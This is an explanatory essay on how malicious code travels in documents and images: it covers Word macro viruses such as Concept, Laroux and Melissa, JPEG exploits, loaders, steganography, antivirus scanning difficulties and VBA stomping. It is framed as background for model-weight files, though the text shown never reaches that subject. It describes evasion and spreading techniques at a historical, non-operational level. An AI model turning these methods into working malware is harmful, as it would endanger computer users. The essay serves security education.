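# Code hidden in Word macros and JPEG images, and what the record implies for model weights

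## Three ways a file can lead to harmful code running

Attackers who want to run code on someone else's computer often send it inside a file that people consider safe, such as a letter, a spreadsheet or a photograph. The practice became widespread in 1995, when a virus called WM/Concept spread through Microsoft Word documents, and intruders later also used JPEG and other image files. Security engineers' three decades of experience with such files may be relevant to a newer type of file, which holds model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. People download these files from strangers and load them into software, much as they do with documents.

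How far the older cases apply to model weights depends on how the harmful code came to run in each case. "A malicious JPEG" can mean a picture that takes over the computer of anyone who views it, or a picture that does nothing until some other program reads it. The two need different defences.

### The basic terms

A carrier is a file of an ordinary, trusted type, such as a Word invoice or a holiday photo, in which an attacker places something harmful, called the payload. The payload may be code, such as a program that records passwords, or data, such as a list of commands for a program the attacker installed earlier. The IEEE overview *Computer viruses* uses "payload" more narrowly, for one of three parts of a virus. The other two are the part that finds new files to infect and the trigger. The broader sense suits pictures better, since a picture may hold a payload that never copies itself.

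The host program is the program that normally opens the carrier, such as Word for a document, an image viewer for a photo, or a machine-learning library for model weights. (Writers on viruses sometimes use "host" to mean the infected file instead.) A loader is separate code, already running on the victim's machine, that takes the payload out of the carrier and uses it. *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists one example, ABK, which is malware that can extract a Windows program from a photo.

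An exploit is input built to trigger a bug in the host program and make the program run the attacker's code. One example is a picture file with a malformed part that makes the viewer overwrite its own memory.

A virus is code that copies itself into other files or programs. All the definitions in the *virus* entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary require this copying, though in everyday speech the word covers any harmful software. One definition adds that a virus becomes active only when someone runs the program it has infected. A macro that steals a password file but never copies itself is malicious, but it isn't a virus.

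### What a JPEG and a Word document contain

A JPEG file holds one compressed picture and labelled segments of extra information. The standard from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, divides the file with two-byte codes called markers. One marker shows where the image starts and another shows where it ends. Many of the markers in between open a segment, which may hold a comment, details the camera recorded about the shot, or the tables an image viewer needs to rebuild the picture. The standard has no marker for program code. The image viewer reads the numbers in the file, computes the colour of each point and draws the result.

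A Word document with macros holds text, formatting and small programs that Word can run. *Guidelines on Active Content and Mobile Code* (Jansen, Winograd and Scarfone, 2008), written for US federal agencies, describes the simplest macro as a recording of keystrokes and menu choices that a user stores under a name and replays by calling that name. More complex macro languages have conditions and loops, which make them comparable to scripting languages. An auto macro has a reserved name that makes Word run it on an event such as opening the document, so it can run without the reader knowing it exists. NIST's *macro virus* entry describes a virus that attaches itself to documents and uses the application's macro facility to run and spread.

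Computers once kept instructions apart from data, and some hardware stored the two in separate banks of memory. Jansen and colleagues explain how that separation eroded. Macros, spreadsheet formulas and scripts in web pages all rely on an interpreter, a program that reads commands from a data file and carries them out. Opening a document in a word processor can therefore have the same effect as running a program. Few readers expect this, because electronic documents look and behave so much like paper. Jansen and colleagues warn that this likeness makes people feel safer than they are, a point they made about web pages but which applies at least as well to Word files.

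### By design, through a bug, or through a loader

The program that opens a file may run a payload hidden in it, either because running embedded code is one of the program's functions or because the program has a bug. If the program never runs the payload, a separate loader has to extract it.

| How the payload comes to run | What the victim must do | What the attacker must already control | What would stop it |
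|---|---|---|---|
| By design: running it is a normal function of the host program | Open the file and, in many cases, agree to run macros | Nothing on the victim's machine | Switching off or restricting the function |
| Through a bug in the host program | Open the file, or view a page or message that contains it; sometimes nothing | Nothing on the victim's machine, but the attacker needs a bug that the victim has not patched | Fixing the bug; isolating the host program limits the damage |
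| Through a loader: the host program never runs it | Nothing with the carrier, which the loader reads | Code already running on the victim's machine | Keeping out or removing the loader; destroying the payload in the carrier |

In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electric power system, intruders known as Sandworm Team sent Office attachments with macros that ran once the recipient permitted them, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *User Execution* (2020). Office was designed to run macros with the user's permission, so Microsoft had no faulty code to repair.

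Pictures can also carry code that is meant to run, if their format is a programming language. PostScript, Adobe's language for describing printed pages, has commands for changing files. Jansen and colleagues point out that an attacker can put such commands into an otherwise harmless image, so that displaying it does damage. Ghostscript, a program that displays PostScript, has a setting that disables the file commands. But a safeguard like this can also disable something that honest users need, and this dilemma arises with every format that contains programs.

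A JPEG can make a viewer run code only if the viewer has a bug, because JPEG is not a programming language. Microsoft (2004) disclosed such a bug in GDI+, a Windows component that many programs used to draw pictures. It was a buffer overrun, which means the component could write more data into a block of memory than the block could hold, and the excess spilled into neighbouring memory. An attacker who controls the excess can sometimes make the program run code of the attacker's choice. According to the alert on the website of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, a victim could trigger the bug by viewing a malicious web page, reading an email with web formatting or opening a crafted JPEG in any vulnerable program. The remedy was to update Windows, but Office XP and some other programs came with their own copies of the faulty component, so their users had to update those programs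 too.

How much the victim has to do depends on the bug. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Exploitation for Client Execution* (2018), browser exploits often need no action beyond ordinary browsing, while Office exploits need the victim to open a file. MITRE ATT&CK also lists "zero-click" exploits, which need no action at all. Besides updates, it recommends sandboxing, which confines a program so that code running inside it can reach little else. Attackers sometimes find a way out of the sandbox.

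A JPEG whose payload waits for a loader needs no bug, and someone who opens it sees only a picture. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Obfuscation* reports that the malware HAMMERTOSS takes its orders from commands that its operators append to image files. The malware Duqu sent data to its operators by appending it to a blank JPEG. Both programs were already running on the victim's machine before they used any pictures, and the same pictures would have done no harm on a machine without them. ATT&CK accordingly lists malicious documents and exploits under "execution", and lists hiding data in images under "defense evasion" because it helps an intruder who is already inside go unnoticed.

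According to MITRE ATT&CK, hiding code in files is hard to prevent because it abuses ordinary system features. The loader is a better target for defenders, since it has to reach the machine somehow and often arrives in a document that runs code by design or through a bug. The spyware Ramsay combined these methods. Its makers distributed it in documents that exploited bugs in Microsoft Office, and they also stored parts of programs in JPEG files inside Word documents. A defender who finds such a JPEG and concludes that the picture infected the computer will look for a bug in the image viewer and miss the one in Office.

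PDFs have been used in all three ways. Jansen and colleagues describe a demonstration in which opening a PDF launched a game. When the user clicked on a moving picture of a peach, a script inside the file ran and tried to mail the PDF to other people. The group APT12 sent its targets malicious PDFs and exploited bugs in Adobe Reader. The malware LightNeuron reads commands that its operators hide in PDFs and JPEGs. Whether a PDF is dangerous therefore depends on which program opens it and what else is running on the machine.

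### Two senses of "hidden"

People call both macros and payloads in pictures "hidden". This can mean that the user doesn't see the payload, or that a scanner (antivirus or mail-filtering software that checks files for signs of harm) doesn't detect it. In many files, the payload is hidden in only one of these ways.

Readers usually don't see a macro, because Word displays a document's text and not its programs. But a scanner built for the format can read macros directly from where Word stores them. The same is true of appended data, which are bytes after the end of a file's proper content. An image viewer stops at the end marker and draws a normal picture, but a scanner that checks past the marker finds the extra bytes immediately.

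Some attackers protect a file with a password and send the recipient instructions for opening it, as MITRE ATT&CK describes. The recipient can then open the file and see what it contains, but a mail scanner without the password can read only encrypted bytes.

Steganography is the practice of hiding data so that neither the user nor a scanner notices it. The malware RegDuke can hide data in the least significant bit, the binary digit that changes a stored number's value least. Changing that bit in an image shifts a colour too slightly for the eye to see, and it leaves no odd segment or trailing bytes for a scanner to find. According to MITRE ATT&CK, detection is difficult unless the hiding process leaves traces that defenders already know.

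A payload can also escape a scanner because nobody built the scanner to look where the payload is hidden. In *Stegomalware*, a survey of malware in images, Chaganti, Ravi and colleagues (2021) observe that security products concentrate on executable files and handle images and audio poorly. Vendors could expose a payload that relies on this gap by updating their scanners.

### Questions to ask of a carrier

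Five questions help to compare types of carrier, such as Word documents, JPEGs and files of model weights.

- What runs it? The answer may be the host program working as intended, the host program with a bug, or a loader, and it identifies the software that a defender has to change or remove.
- How much fits? A whole program needs far more room than a web address or a command. Small capacity is only a partial comfort, because a small payload can fetch a larger one. At the end of 2017 one group hid a few commands in a PNG image, and those commands downloaded a further script that gathered information about the victim's machine.
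- Who looks inside? Before macro viruses, antivirus researchers could confine their searches to executable programs and to the sectors from which a disk starts up. Afterwards, as O'Reilly's *Macro Viruses* recounts, their scanners had to examine every kind of file.
- Can it be cleaned? Sanitising means rebuilding or altering a file so as to remove or destroy a payload, whether or not anyone has detected one. It works well where the carrier tolerates change. A photo with slightly different colours is still the same photo to its owner, and a document without its macros still has its text, although the owner loses whatever useful work the macros did.
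- What would it cost to forbid? For documents and web pages that contain programs, Jansen and colleagues considered a ban often impractical, because online banking, research databases and much commercial software depended on them. Radack (2008), in *Using Active Content and Mobile Code and Safeguarding the Security of Information*, a bulletin for a wider readership, came to the same view.

Images are harder to block than macros. Chaganti and colleagues reject blocking image formats because companies use them so heavily that a block could halt business. An office can turn off macros and still exchange text. But when the payload is in a photo's colour values, there is no separate function to turn off, so the office has to alter the photo, refuse it or let it through.

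## Macro viruses from the first demonstration to Melissa

By the early 1990s, a few researchers had known for years that a document could in principle carry a virus. Most users and many experts believed it could not, because they thought nothing in a document ran, so hardly anyone saw a reason to turn off macros.

### Early warnings, and a spreadsheet epidemic that never came

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, made the general argument that because interpreters exist, whether a file is data or a program depends on what reads it. According to Cohen, a virus can spread as far as information travels if people share files, recipients can pass them on, and the receiving system can treat them as programs. Cohen's example of a system that no virus could infect was one that only displays files and so never changes anything. Such a system might be enough for reading mail, but word processors and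 spreadsheets were gaining ever more powerful macro languages.

According to O'Reilly, the early virus researchers Cohen and Ralf Burger discussed macro viruses in the 1980s, and Harold Highland wrote a security paper about them in 1989. The antivirus industry expected them in the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 or the word processor WordPerfect and was puzzled when they never became common there.

*Macro Viruses* (Muttik, 1999), a series for the trade journal Virus Bulletin, explains that a self-copying Lotus 1-2-3 macro was possible, as researchers had shown long before. But the macro language was crude and could reach files only by working through the program's menus, so the user would have seen the infection happen on the screen.

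CIAC's *Winword Macro Viruses* (1996), a bulletin from the US Department of Energy's computer incident team, instead emphasizes automatic execution. Early versions of Lotus could play back keystrokes, but in CIAC's view a macro virus becomes possible only when an event, such as opening a file, can start a macro without a command from the user. Muttik's explanation seems stronger for Lotus, because users would still have seen a self-starting macro running on the screen.

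### McNamara's demonstration

In early December 1994, a hoax spread on the internet claiming that opening an email titled "Goodtimes" would infect the reader's computer. Most experts dismissed it because they believed that only a program could pass on a virus. The same month, the researcher Joel McNamara wrote a virus that travelled in a Word document. His paper *Document Macro Viruses* explained how it worked, and the Word version carried the virus so that readers could try it.

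McNamara called the virus DMV, for "document macro virus". Word had five auto macros, which ran when the user started Word, created a document, opened one, closed one or quit. DMV used the one for closing. It copied itself into NORMAL.DOT, the template of settings and macros that Word loads at startup and uses for new documents unless the user picks another. After that, whenever the user closed a document, the macro ran and copied itself into that document. DMV displayed a message box at every step.

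Word stored macros only in templates, whose names normally ended in .DOT, and not in ordinary .DOC documents. McNamara got round this apparent safeguard by having the macro save the user's document as a template while keeping the .DOC ending. Word went by the contents of the file and ignored the ending, so the user still saw what looked like a normal document.

McNamara thought malicious programmers would inevitably find the method, and he expected such viruses to spread from Windows to the Macintosh. He asked antivirus companies to search documents for auto macros, and software makers to have their programs prompt the user before running one, which Microsoft later did. Neither safeguard was in place when the first serious macro virus appeared eight months after the paper. The demonstration virus, DMV, also escaped, with its message boxes intact, and accounted for one of the 344 virus incidents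 that Virus Bulletin (1996) listed for June 1996.

### How Concept copied itself

WM/Concept appeared in the summer of 1995. In *Concept*, a review of the virus's first year, Wells dates the first description to 9 August, when Sarah Gordon of the antivirus company Command Software posted one to fellow specialists. Gordon then published a full analysis.

According to Gordon's *What a (Winword.)Concept*, infection began when the user opened a document that carried the virus. Word looked for a macro named AutoOpen and ran it without asking or telling the user. Concept's AutoOpen macro first checked which macros the user already had. It stopped if the user's global macros included one called PayLoad, which meant the computer was already infected. It also stopped if the user had a macro called FileSaveAs, a case the virus's author labeled "TooMuchTrouble".

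If neither macro was there, Concept copied four macros into NORMAL.DOT and displayed a small box containing the number 1. Its author apparently meant the number to count infections, but the macro stored the count under one name and looked it up under another, so the number never got past 1.

One of the four macros was named FileSaveAs, the same name as Word's built-in "Save As" command. When the names matched, Word ran the macro instead of the command. A user who chose Save As on an infected computer still saw the usual dialog box, but the macro also wrote the virus into the saved file, including an AutoOpen macro to infect the next reader's computer. Wells points out that Word used the same command whenever someone saved a new document for the first time. New letters and reports therefore became carriers even if the user had never chosen Save As.

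A document infected with Concept could infect only the template, NORMAL.DOT, and an infected template could infect only documents. A user could delete the macros from the template in a minute or so, but the next infected document would put them back. Most later Word viruses also spread from document to template and back, which Muttik calls their typical life cycle.

The macro named PayLoad never ran and contained only the remark "That's enough to prove my point." Gordon warned that a trivial change would make it do something, and other authors soon wrote viruses that did more. By February 1996 CIAC was describing FormatC, which tried to format the hard drive, and Hot, which about two weeks after infection began to erase documents as the user opened them. Nuclear added a protest against French nuclear tests to some printed pages. Colors took over the menu command for listing macros, so users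 could not use it to find the virus.

### How common macro viruses became

Microsoft helped Concept spread. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95* reported in September 1995 that the company had unknowingly put the virus on a CD-ROM it sent to hardware manufacturers for testing Windows 95. Microsoft said at the time that less than 0.5 percent of the Word users who called for help were reporting the virus. Wells adds that Digital Equipment Corporation also shipped it on CD-ROM, and thinks later viruses might not be so lucky. Arthur's article in the Independent, *Following the wrong script*, repeats an industry rumour that a Microsoft contractor wrote Concept. Microsoft never confirmed it.

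The two main sets of figures from the period are Virus Bulletin's monthly tables of reported incidents and the yearly surveys by the National Computer Security Association (NCSA), later renamed ICSA. The tables include one for June 1996 and another in Virus Bulletin (1999). For NCSA (1997), interviewers telephoned the people in charge of virus problems at 300 large North American sites. Enterprise Systems Journal's *Viruses Breed Macro-Level Headaches for Companies* (1999) reported the results of the 1998 survey.

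| Period | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1996 | Share of reported incidents | Concept 19.5% (67 of 344); next was Form.A, a boot-sector virus, with 9.9% | Virus Bulletin |
| Early 1997 | Infections at 300 sites | Macro viruses 80% of infections; Concept at 49% of sites | NCSA |
| 1997–98 | Infections per 1,000 computers | Concept 3.8, Wazzu 2.5, CAP 1.6, Laroux 0.8 (all macro viruses) | Enterprise Systems Journal |
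| August 1999 | Share of reported incidents | Macro viruses 86.0% | Virus Bulletin |

The ranking is more reliable than the numbers. NCSA warned that its respondents' estimates could be off by as much as 50% in some cases. Its figure of 49% for Concept also looks too high. In the survey's detailed table, 34% of respondents named Concept and another 15% said only "Word macro", and the 49% appears to be the sum of the two. NCSA first put the infection rate for February 1997 at about 33 per 1,000 computers per month, and later at about 21. A single macro virus, ColdApe, accounts for 897 of the 1,891 reports in Virus Bulletin's table for August 1999. Without it, macro viruses still make up about 73% of the remaining reports, down from 86%.

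The reported growth rates may also be unreliable. *Trapping the World's Most Prevalent Viruses*, which draws on NCSA's survey, says macro virus infections doubled about every four months in 1996, or grew roughly eightfold over a year. Yet NCSA's respondents reported 11,481 Concept incidents for the first half of 1996 and 13,662 for the second, a rise of only about a fifth, and then 10,750 for the first two months of 1997 alone. Some of that jump may be real, but people interviewed in March remember February better than the previous summer, and NCSA acknowledged this bias.

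The number of different macro viruses grew faster than the number in circulation. CIAC knew of six in February 1996. Muttik put the total at about 5,000 in September 1999, and a few years later the antivirus company Sophos told Arthur there were about 10,000. But all the reports in Virus Bulletin's August 1999 table came from 58 viruses of all kinds, not only macro viruses. Concept was no longer among the 23 that the table listed by name.

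### Laroux moves the method to Excel

Virus Bulletin's editor had thought an Excel virus inevitable ever since Concept. Excel was becoming the standard spreadsheet, and its macro language, Visual Basic for Applications, was much more powerful than Word's. Microsoft first learned of such a virus, Laroux, in July 1996, according to its *The MS Excel Virus Search 1.2 Add-In*. Solomon (1997), in *MS-Word Macro Viruses*, calls Laroux the first *working* macro virus for Excel. McNamara had already written an Excel version of DMV, which CIAC described as working in the same way as the Word version, so CIAC and Solomon disagree about whether that earlier virus worked.

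Gordon analyzed Laroux in the August 1996 issue of Virus Bulletin. Opening an infected workbook ran an auto macro, which arranged for a second macro to run whenever the user switched to another sheet. The second macro copied the virus into PERSONAL.XLS, which served the same purpose as NORMAL.DOT because Excel opens it every time it starts. From there the virus added itself to other workbooks on a hidden sheet. Like Concept, Laroux did no deliberate damage. Any Excel workbook could hold macros, so Laroux didn't have to disguise one type of file as another, the way Concept did.

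The Excel virus Laroux was the fourth most common virus in the ICSA survey for 1997–98. In August 1999, three years after its discovery, Virus Bulletin listed 81 reports of it, against 53 for the far more famous Melissa. Arthur writes that Excel viruses "never caught on", partly because people seldom swap spreadsheets, but these figures don't support that.

### Melissa

Melissa mailed itself, whereas Concept and Laroux spread only when people passed on an infected file. By early 1999 email had become the main route for viruses in general. ZDNet's *Study* (1999) reported that email accounted for more than half of infections in ICSA's survey for that year, up from 32% in 1998, while the share from floppy disks fell from two-thirds to 39%.

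CERT, the computer security response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, began receiving reports of Melissa at about 2 p.m. US Eastern time on Friday 26 March 1999 (CERT, 1999). The virus arrived in a Word document attached to an email. The subject line read "Important Message From" followed by the sender's full name, and the text said the attachment was the document the recipient had asked for. The recipient usually knew the sender, because the virus took addresses from the sender's address book.

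If the recipient opened the document in Word 97 or Word 2000 with macros enabled, the virus ran. It first lowered Word's macro security settings to prevent future warnings. Then it checked the Windows registry, where programs keep their settings, for a mark showing that it had already mailed itself from that computer. If there was no mark, it used Microsoft Outlook to send the infected document to the first 50 entries in every address book the user could read, and then set the mark. Finally, it infected NORMAL.DOT, as Concept had done.

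This last step could leak private documents. Once the template was infected, the user's new documents carried the virus. If a colleague opened one on an uninfected computer, Melissa mailed that document to the first 50 entries in the colleague's address book.

Melissa spread faster than any earlier macro virus, although it exploited no new bug. CERT declined to call it a worm, a program that spreads without help, because someone had to open each attachment. By Monday 29 March it had reached more than 100,000 computers, and CERT had first-hand reports from more than 300 organisations. One site received 32,000 copies of the message within 45 minutes, and some sites took their mail systems offline. The volume of mail could disrupt an organisation even where few of its computers were infected.

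The virus could spread so fast because each infected computer mailed it to 50 people. Suppose that no two senders have a contact in common and that every recipient opens the document on a computer from which the virus can mail itself again. The first computer then infects 50 others, those infect 2,500, and those infect 125,000. That makes 127,550 infected computers after three rounds, not counting the first.

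CERT's figure for the first weekend is similar, but the outbreak almost certainly took more than three rounds, with far fewer infections in each. People who work together have many of the same contacts, so a large share of the messages went to computers the virus had already reached. Some recipients never opened the attachment or had macros disabled, and administrators began to block the messages. Computers without Outlook sent nothing, and neither did Macintoshes, although they could store infected files. However, some infected computers sent the virus to many more people than others, because an address book entry could be a mailing list with hundreds of members, and some users had several address books.

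Melissa could spread quickly even if few of the 50 recipients of each mailing became infected. If each infected computer had infected just over three others, the tenth round alone would have added 100,000. That rate requires only about one recipient in sixteen to open the document on a suitable computer.

ICSA was conducting its 1999 survey when Melissa struck. *Special case* (1999), an excerpt from the results, covers respondents with 482,869 PCs between them, of which Melissa infected 3,650, or 7.6 per 1,000. All the infected PCs were in 20 organisations, where the rate was 76 per 1,000, and most organisations in the sample had no infections. The survey found no significant difference between Melissa and other serious virus outbreaks in server downtime, recovery time or cost, but with only 20 Melissa cases it could have missed anything short of a large difference.

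### Which conditions mattered

Writers at the time gave several reasons for the success of macro viruses: macros ran automatically, people constantly exchanged documents and trusted the senders, the macro language was easy to use, and Word ran on several operating systems. Two programs sold by Lotus, the spreadsheet 1-2-3 and the word processor Ami Pro, also had macros, but neither had an epidemic. Comparing them with Word helps to show which of these reasons mattered most.

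Concept relied on Word running macros automatically. When Wells switched off Word's auto macros and opened an infected document, NORMAL.DOT stayed clean. Muttik describes a Word 6 or 7 document that contains the virus but has a single bit set to mark the file as text only. Word then doesn't look for macros, and the virus stays dormant until something changes the bit.

A macro virus had to start automatically and also copy itself without the user noticing. According to Muttik, Lotus 1-2-3 was popular and its macros were easy to write, but they couldn't copy themselves unnoticed because every file operation showed on the screen. Word's macro language could change the global template without the user seeing it.

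The first macro virus for Ami Pro, Green Stripe, appeared in January 1996. F-Secure's *Green Stripe* explains that it was unlikely to spread because Ami Pro stored a document's macros in a separate file, while Word kept them in the document itself. Someone who gave a colleague an Ami Pro document would probably not include the macro file, which contained the virus. The infection was also easy to notice, because all the documents in the user's default folder flashed up on the screen one after another.

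Ami Pro documents also did not circulate widely, as Krukov (1996) notes in *In the Beginning was the Word*. Krukov argues that viruses spread internationally only where a system is well documented and many people exchange programs for it. Before Concept, DOS was the system that met these conditions. Word documents then took over the role of programs. CIAC thought documents moved around an organisation much more than programs did, because they pass from one computer to the next as different people write and edit them. Green Stripe therefore had at least two handicaps, and we can't tell from its failure which was decisive. But the separate macro file would have hampered a virus even if Ami Pro had been as popular as Word.

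Melissa is better evidence of how trust in the sender helps a virus spread than either of these programs, which offer little. Concept relied only on people's habit of opening colleagues' documents, and it took until March 1996, some seven months after it was first described, to reach the top of Virus Bulletin's table. Melissa added a familiar name and a personal note, and reached 100,000 computers in three days. Some of that speed must be due to trust, but Melissa also mailed itself, and the two effects are hard to separate.

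An easy macro language did more to increase the number of viruses than to help any one of them spread. Earlier virus writers had mostly needed assembly language, which gives the processor its instructions one by one. Word's macro language was a form of Basic, and Gordon thought Concept's techniques were so simple that "any idiot" could reuse them. Thousands of variants followed. But Concept had become the most common virus in the world before any other macro virus was common. Lotus macros, which a user could record without programming, led to no epidemic.

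Concept infected Word on both Windows and the Macintosh, which helped it spread, but it worked only in versions of Word that used the English-language form of the macro language. Melissa could mail itself only from Windows, and Gordon suspected that Laroux would not copy itself on a Macintosh at all. Melissa and Laroux still spread widely because so many offices used Windows and Microsoft Office.

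## Why scanners struggled to recognise malicious macros

When Concept appeared, antivirus companies first had to learn how to find a macro in a document. Even then, a scanner and Word could read the same file differently, so the scanner could miss code that Word would run or flag code that Word would never run. Scanners for model files later had the same problem.

### A file system inside a file

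Word, Excel and PowerPoint stored their files in the OLE2 format, short for Object Linking and Embedding. Muttik describes an OLE2 file as "a file system within a file". Like a disk, it consists of blocks, with a table that shows which blocks belong together and a directory of named streams. One stream might hold the text of a letter, another a picture, and a third a complete OLE2 file with its own streams. A spreadsheet can therefore be embedded in a presentation, and the spreadsheet's macros may run if the reader double-clicks on it. PowerPoint also compressed embedded files, so a scanner had to unpack them before searching them.

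Krukov called this format the "most undocumented of file formats". Researchers had to work out its layout from existing files and programs. To find the macros in a Word document, a scanner had to locate the right stream, follow a pointer to the area that held template data, look there for a table of macros, and use the table to find each macro's code. Excel's layout was even more complicated. In November 1996, four months after Microsoft learned of Laroux, there was still no standard way to remove a virus from a workbook. Microsoft later shared details of its macro formats with FRISK, an Icelandic antivirus company, but only under a non-disclosure agreement, as FRISK's researcher Bontchev mentions in *The "Pros" and "Cons" of WordBasic Virus Upconversion*.

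Scanners had to understand a document's layout, because searching its raw bytes could also match leftover data. OLE2 files often have unused blocks that still contain parts of earlier versions. According to Muttik, users often panicked when they found the word "laroux" many times in a workbook that had no macros. The word was in the unused blocks, and Excel would never have run anything from there.

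The template bit, which determined whether Word 6 and 7 looked for macros in a document, caused similar confusion. If the bit was off, a scanner could correctly find a virus that was dormant. When someone deleted all the macros from an infected document, the bit stayed on, and Word would still save the clean document only as a template. Office 97 ignored the bit and checked whether the file had a storage area for macros, so it could display its macro warning for a file whose storage area was empty.

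### Identifying a virus that keeps changing

Most scanners traditionally searched for a scan string, a short sequence of bytes taken from a known virus. Bontchev's *Macro Virus Identification Problems* describes an antivirus company that confused two viruses because its scan string matched both. The company issued a press release warning that a destructive virus called Tedious was about to activate. Tedious had no activation date and did no deliberate damage, but the string also matched Bandung, which was destructive and widespread.

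Bontchev wanted scanners to identify each virus exactly by computing a checksum, a number that changes if any fixed part of the virus changes. This precision mattered because a version of the Wazzu virus that altered people's data could differ by a single byte from one that did nothing. It mattered even more for removal. Users could replace an infected program with a clean copy, but documents change constantly and people seldom have a clean backup of the latest version, so the scanner had to remove the virus and leave the text and the user's own macros intact.

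To do so, it needed a definition of where the virus began and ended. Many macro viruses consisted of several macros, and one had a couple of dozen. Bontchev defined a macro virus as a set of macros that can copy itself repeatedly from document to document. By this definition, a virus that loses or gains a macro becomes a different virus if the new set can still copy itself, and this happened often:

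- Rapi had a bug that left some of its macros behind when the user chose Save instead of Save As. It lost macros twice before settling into a smaller set that still spread.
- Cebu copied every macro in an infected document, including the user's own. One of FRISK's customers suspected a virus and installed ScanProt, Microsoft's removal tool, which itself consisted of macros. Cebu then spread ScanProt's macros through the customer's documents.
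- Npad had about 200 variants. Muttik attributes all of them except the original to errors that occurred while Word was copying macros, for instance when someone removed a floppy disk too early. Many damaged viruses still worked because Word's macro language could skip faulty lines.

Muttik considers such damage the main source of new macro viruses in 1997 and 1998. The thousands of known variants are therefore a poor guide to how many people were writing viruses.

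Scanners also created new viruses. Suppose Concept had infected a user's global template and another virus, Dzt, then infected it too, replacing Concept's FileSaveAs macro with its own macro of the same name. A careless scanner would recognise Concept and delete every macro that shared a name with one of Concept's macros, including Dzt's FileSaveAs. This would leave a single Dzt macro, which could spread by itself. Bontchev reports that many scanners on the market would have produced this new virus, Dzt.B. Checking the contents of each macro before deleting it would have prevented the error.

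Even exact identification is not enough if a virus writer leaves a known virus unchanged and adds further macros to it, a problem Muttik pointed out to Bontchev. The scanner would correctly identify and remove the known virus, but the remaining macros might form another virus or destroy data once the known one was gone. Bontchev knew of only partial solutions, and the safest was to delete every macro in an infected document. FRISK had once done this with Word documents and received a great many complaints from users who relied on their own macros.

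### Word 97 turns old viruses into new ones

Office 97 replaced Word's old macro language, WordBasic, with Visual Basic for Applications (VBA). To spare customers from rewriting their macros, Word 97 translated them automatically when a user opened an old document. About a thousand WordBasic viruses existed by then, and Word translated many of them too. A translated virus usually did much the same as the original, but its bytes were completely different, so a scanner that recognised the original would miss the translation.

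Scan strings, the fixed byte sequences that scanners search for, were nearly useless for the new macro language, VBA. Bontchev explains that the fixed stretches of a stored VBA program could be as short as two bytes, separated by pointers that varied from file to file. Antivirus companies needed months to redesign their products.

Antivirus companies also faced an ethical dilemma. To detect a translated virus, they needed a sample, and the easy way to get one was to open the old virus in Word 97. But that meant creating a new virus, which antivirus researchers had promised never to do, partly because of persistent rumours that they wrote viruses to increase sales.

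Some companies translated their collections anyway. They argued that customers who upgraded would produce the same viruses by accident and deserved protection beforehand. They also agreed that nobody should share the samples, even with other researchers.

Bontchev had at first done the same with three or four Excel viruses, and added the translations to the list of viruses that FRISK's scanner could detect. FRISK gave the translations to nobody, but someone later anonymously uploaded a large collection from a virus exchange site to FRISK's server, and it contained exactly those translations. Bontchev concluded that the site's owner had used the scanner to sort the collection, noticed that some listed viruses were missing, and made them. This is an inference from one incident, but it suggests that even announcing such a virus could lead others to create it.

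Samples made in a laboratory might not have helped much in any case. The translation depended on obscure settings, such as how many spaces the user's macro editor substituted for a tab, and some text came out differently on a Macintosh. A scanner built to match the laboratory's version exactly could miss the version on a customer's computer.

Bontchev's alternative was to cut each virus into parts that could not copy themselves, translate the parts separately and compute the checksum from the results, so the process never produced a working virus. Bontchev prepared checksums this way for the whole Wazzu family and asked a researcher at a company that did translate viruses to test them. The scanner identified every translated Wazzu virus in that company's collection. A test on one family can't show that the method always works, but it undermines the claim that companies had to create viruses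 to detect them.

The threat also turned out to be small. In June 1998, about eighteen months after the release of Office 97, a widely used list of viruses in circulation included only five translated Word viruses. Bontchev thought this was partly because many organisations had put off upgrading. The finished version of Word 97 also refused to translate several of the most common viruses, including Concept, although the widely distributed test versions had no such check. A later update stopped all known translated viruses from spreading. Companies that translated their collections in early 1997 could not have known any of this, so their worry was reasonable even if their solution was not the best one.

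### Macros that start without a reserved name

A macro could start when the user chose a menu item, clicked a button or pressed a key, as well as through an auto macro. One virus, Gangsterz, attached itself to frequently used keys. According to Krukov, a running macro could also schedule another for a particular time of day. Some antivirus companies assumed that all macro viruses relied on auto macros, because the early ones did. In *Possible Macro Virus Attacks and How to Prevent Them* (1996), Bontchev argued that this assumption was wrong and had led to inadequate products.

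Muttik observed three years later that probably every macro virus in circulation used auto macros, and that viruses without them spread too poorly to survive. The two views are compatible, because virus writers had little reason to use anything else while auto macros worked. Their habits therefore do not show what they would have done if Microsoft had switched auto macros off. Switching them off would have stopped most of the viruses of the time, at least for a while. But a scanner could not safely assume that a document without auto macros was clean. Bontchev's warning applied mainly to products that looked for suspicious features instead of known viruses.

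### Word's own check misses a macro

Word's built-in check for macros had a similar gap, even though Microsoft did not have to reverse-engineer its own format. When a user opened a document, one part of Word looked for macros and applied the user's security settings, and another part ran them. Microsoft (2001) disclosed in bulletin MS01-034 that an attacker could alter a document so that the first part found no macros but the second part still ran them, without any warning to the user.

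Microsoft had intended that any change that hid a macro from the check would also damage the macro so that it couldn't run. The bulletin reports one case in which the macro still ran. The flaw affected Word 97 through Word 2002, and an attacker could use it to run a macro that turned off the security settings, leaving the user open to ordinary macro viruses. The attacker had to edit the file's bytes directly because Word itself could not produce such a document.

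The attack combined two ways a file can cause harm. Word ran the macro by design, but a bug let the macro bypass the user's security settings. Microsoft could therefore fix the problem without removing macros from Word, by releasing an update that made the security check work on altered documents too.

### VBA stomping

Office stores each VBA macro twice, as compressed source code that a person can read and as compiled code, known as p-code, that Office can run directly. In 1999 Muttik noted that p-code could run even if damage to the file had destroyed the source. Some scanners read the source and others read the p-code, so they gave different results on damaged files.

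Attackers later caused such mismatches deliberately. In VBA stomping, the source is missing or looks harmless, while the p-code is malicious. *Analysis and Correlation of Visual Evidence in Campaigns of Malicious Office Documents* (2021) explains that this defeats tools that only extract the source. According to NVISO's *Evidence of VBA Purging Found in Malicious Documents* (2020), Bontchev hinted at the technique in 2016, and it got its name in late 2018. In April 2019, Stevens's *Malicious VBA Office Document Without Source Code* analysed a malicious Word document from a real attack, with its source wiped.

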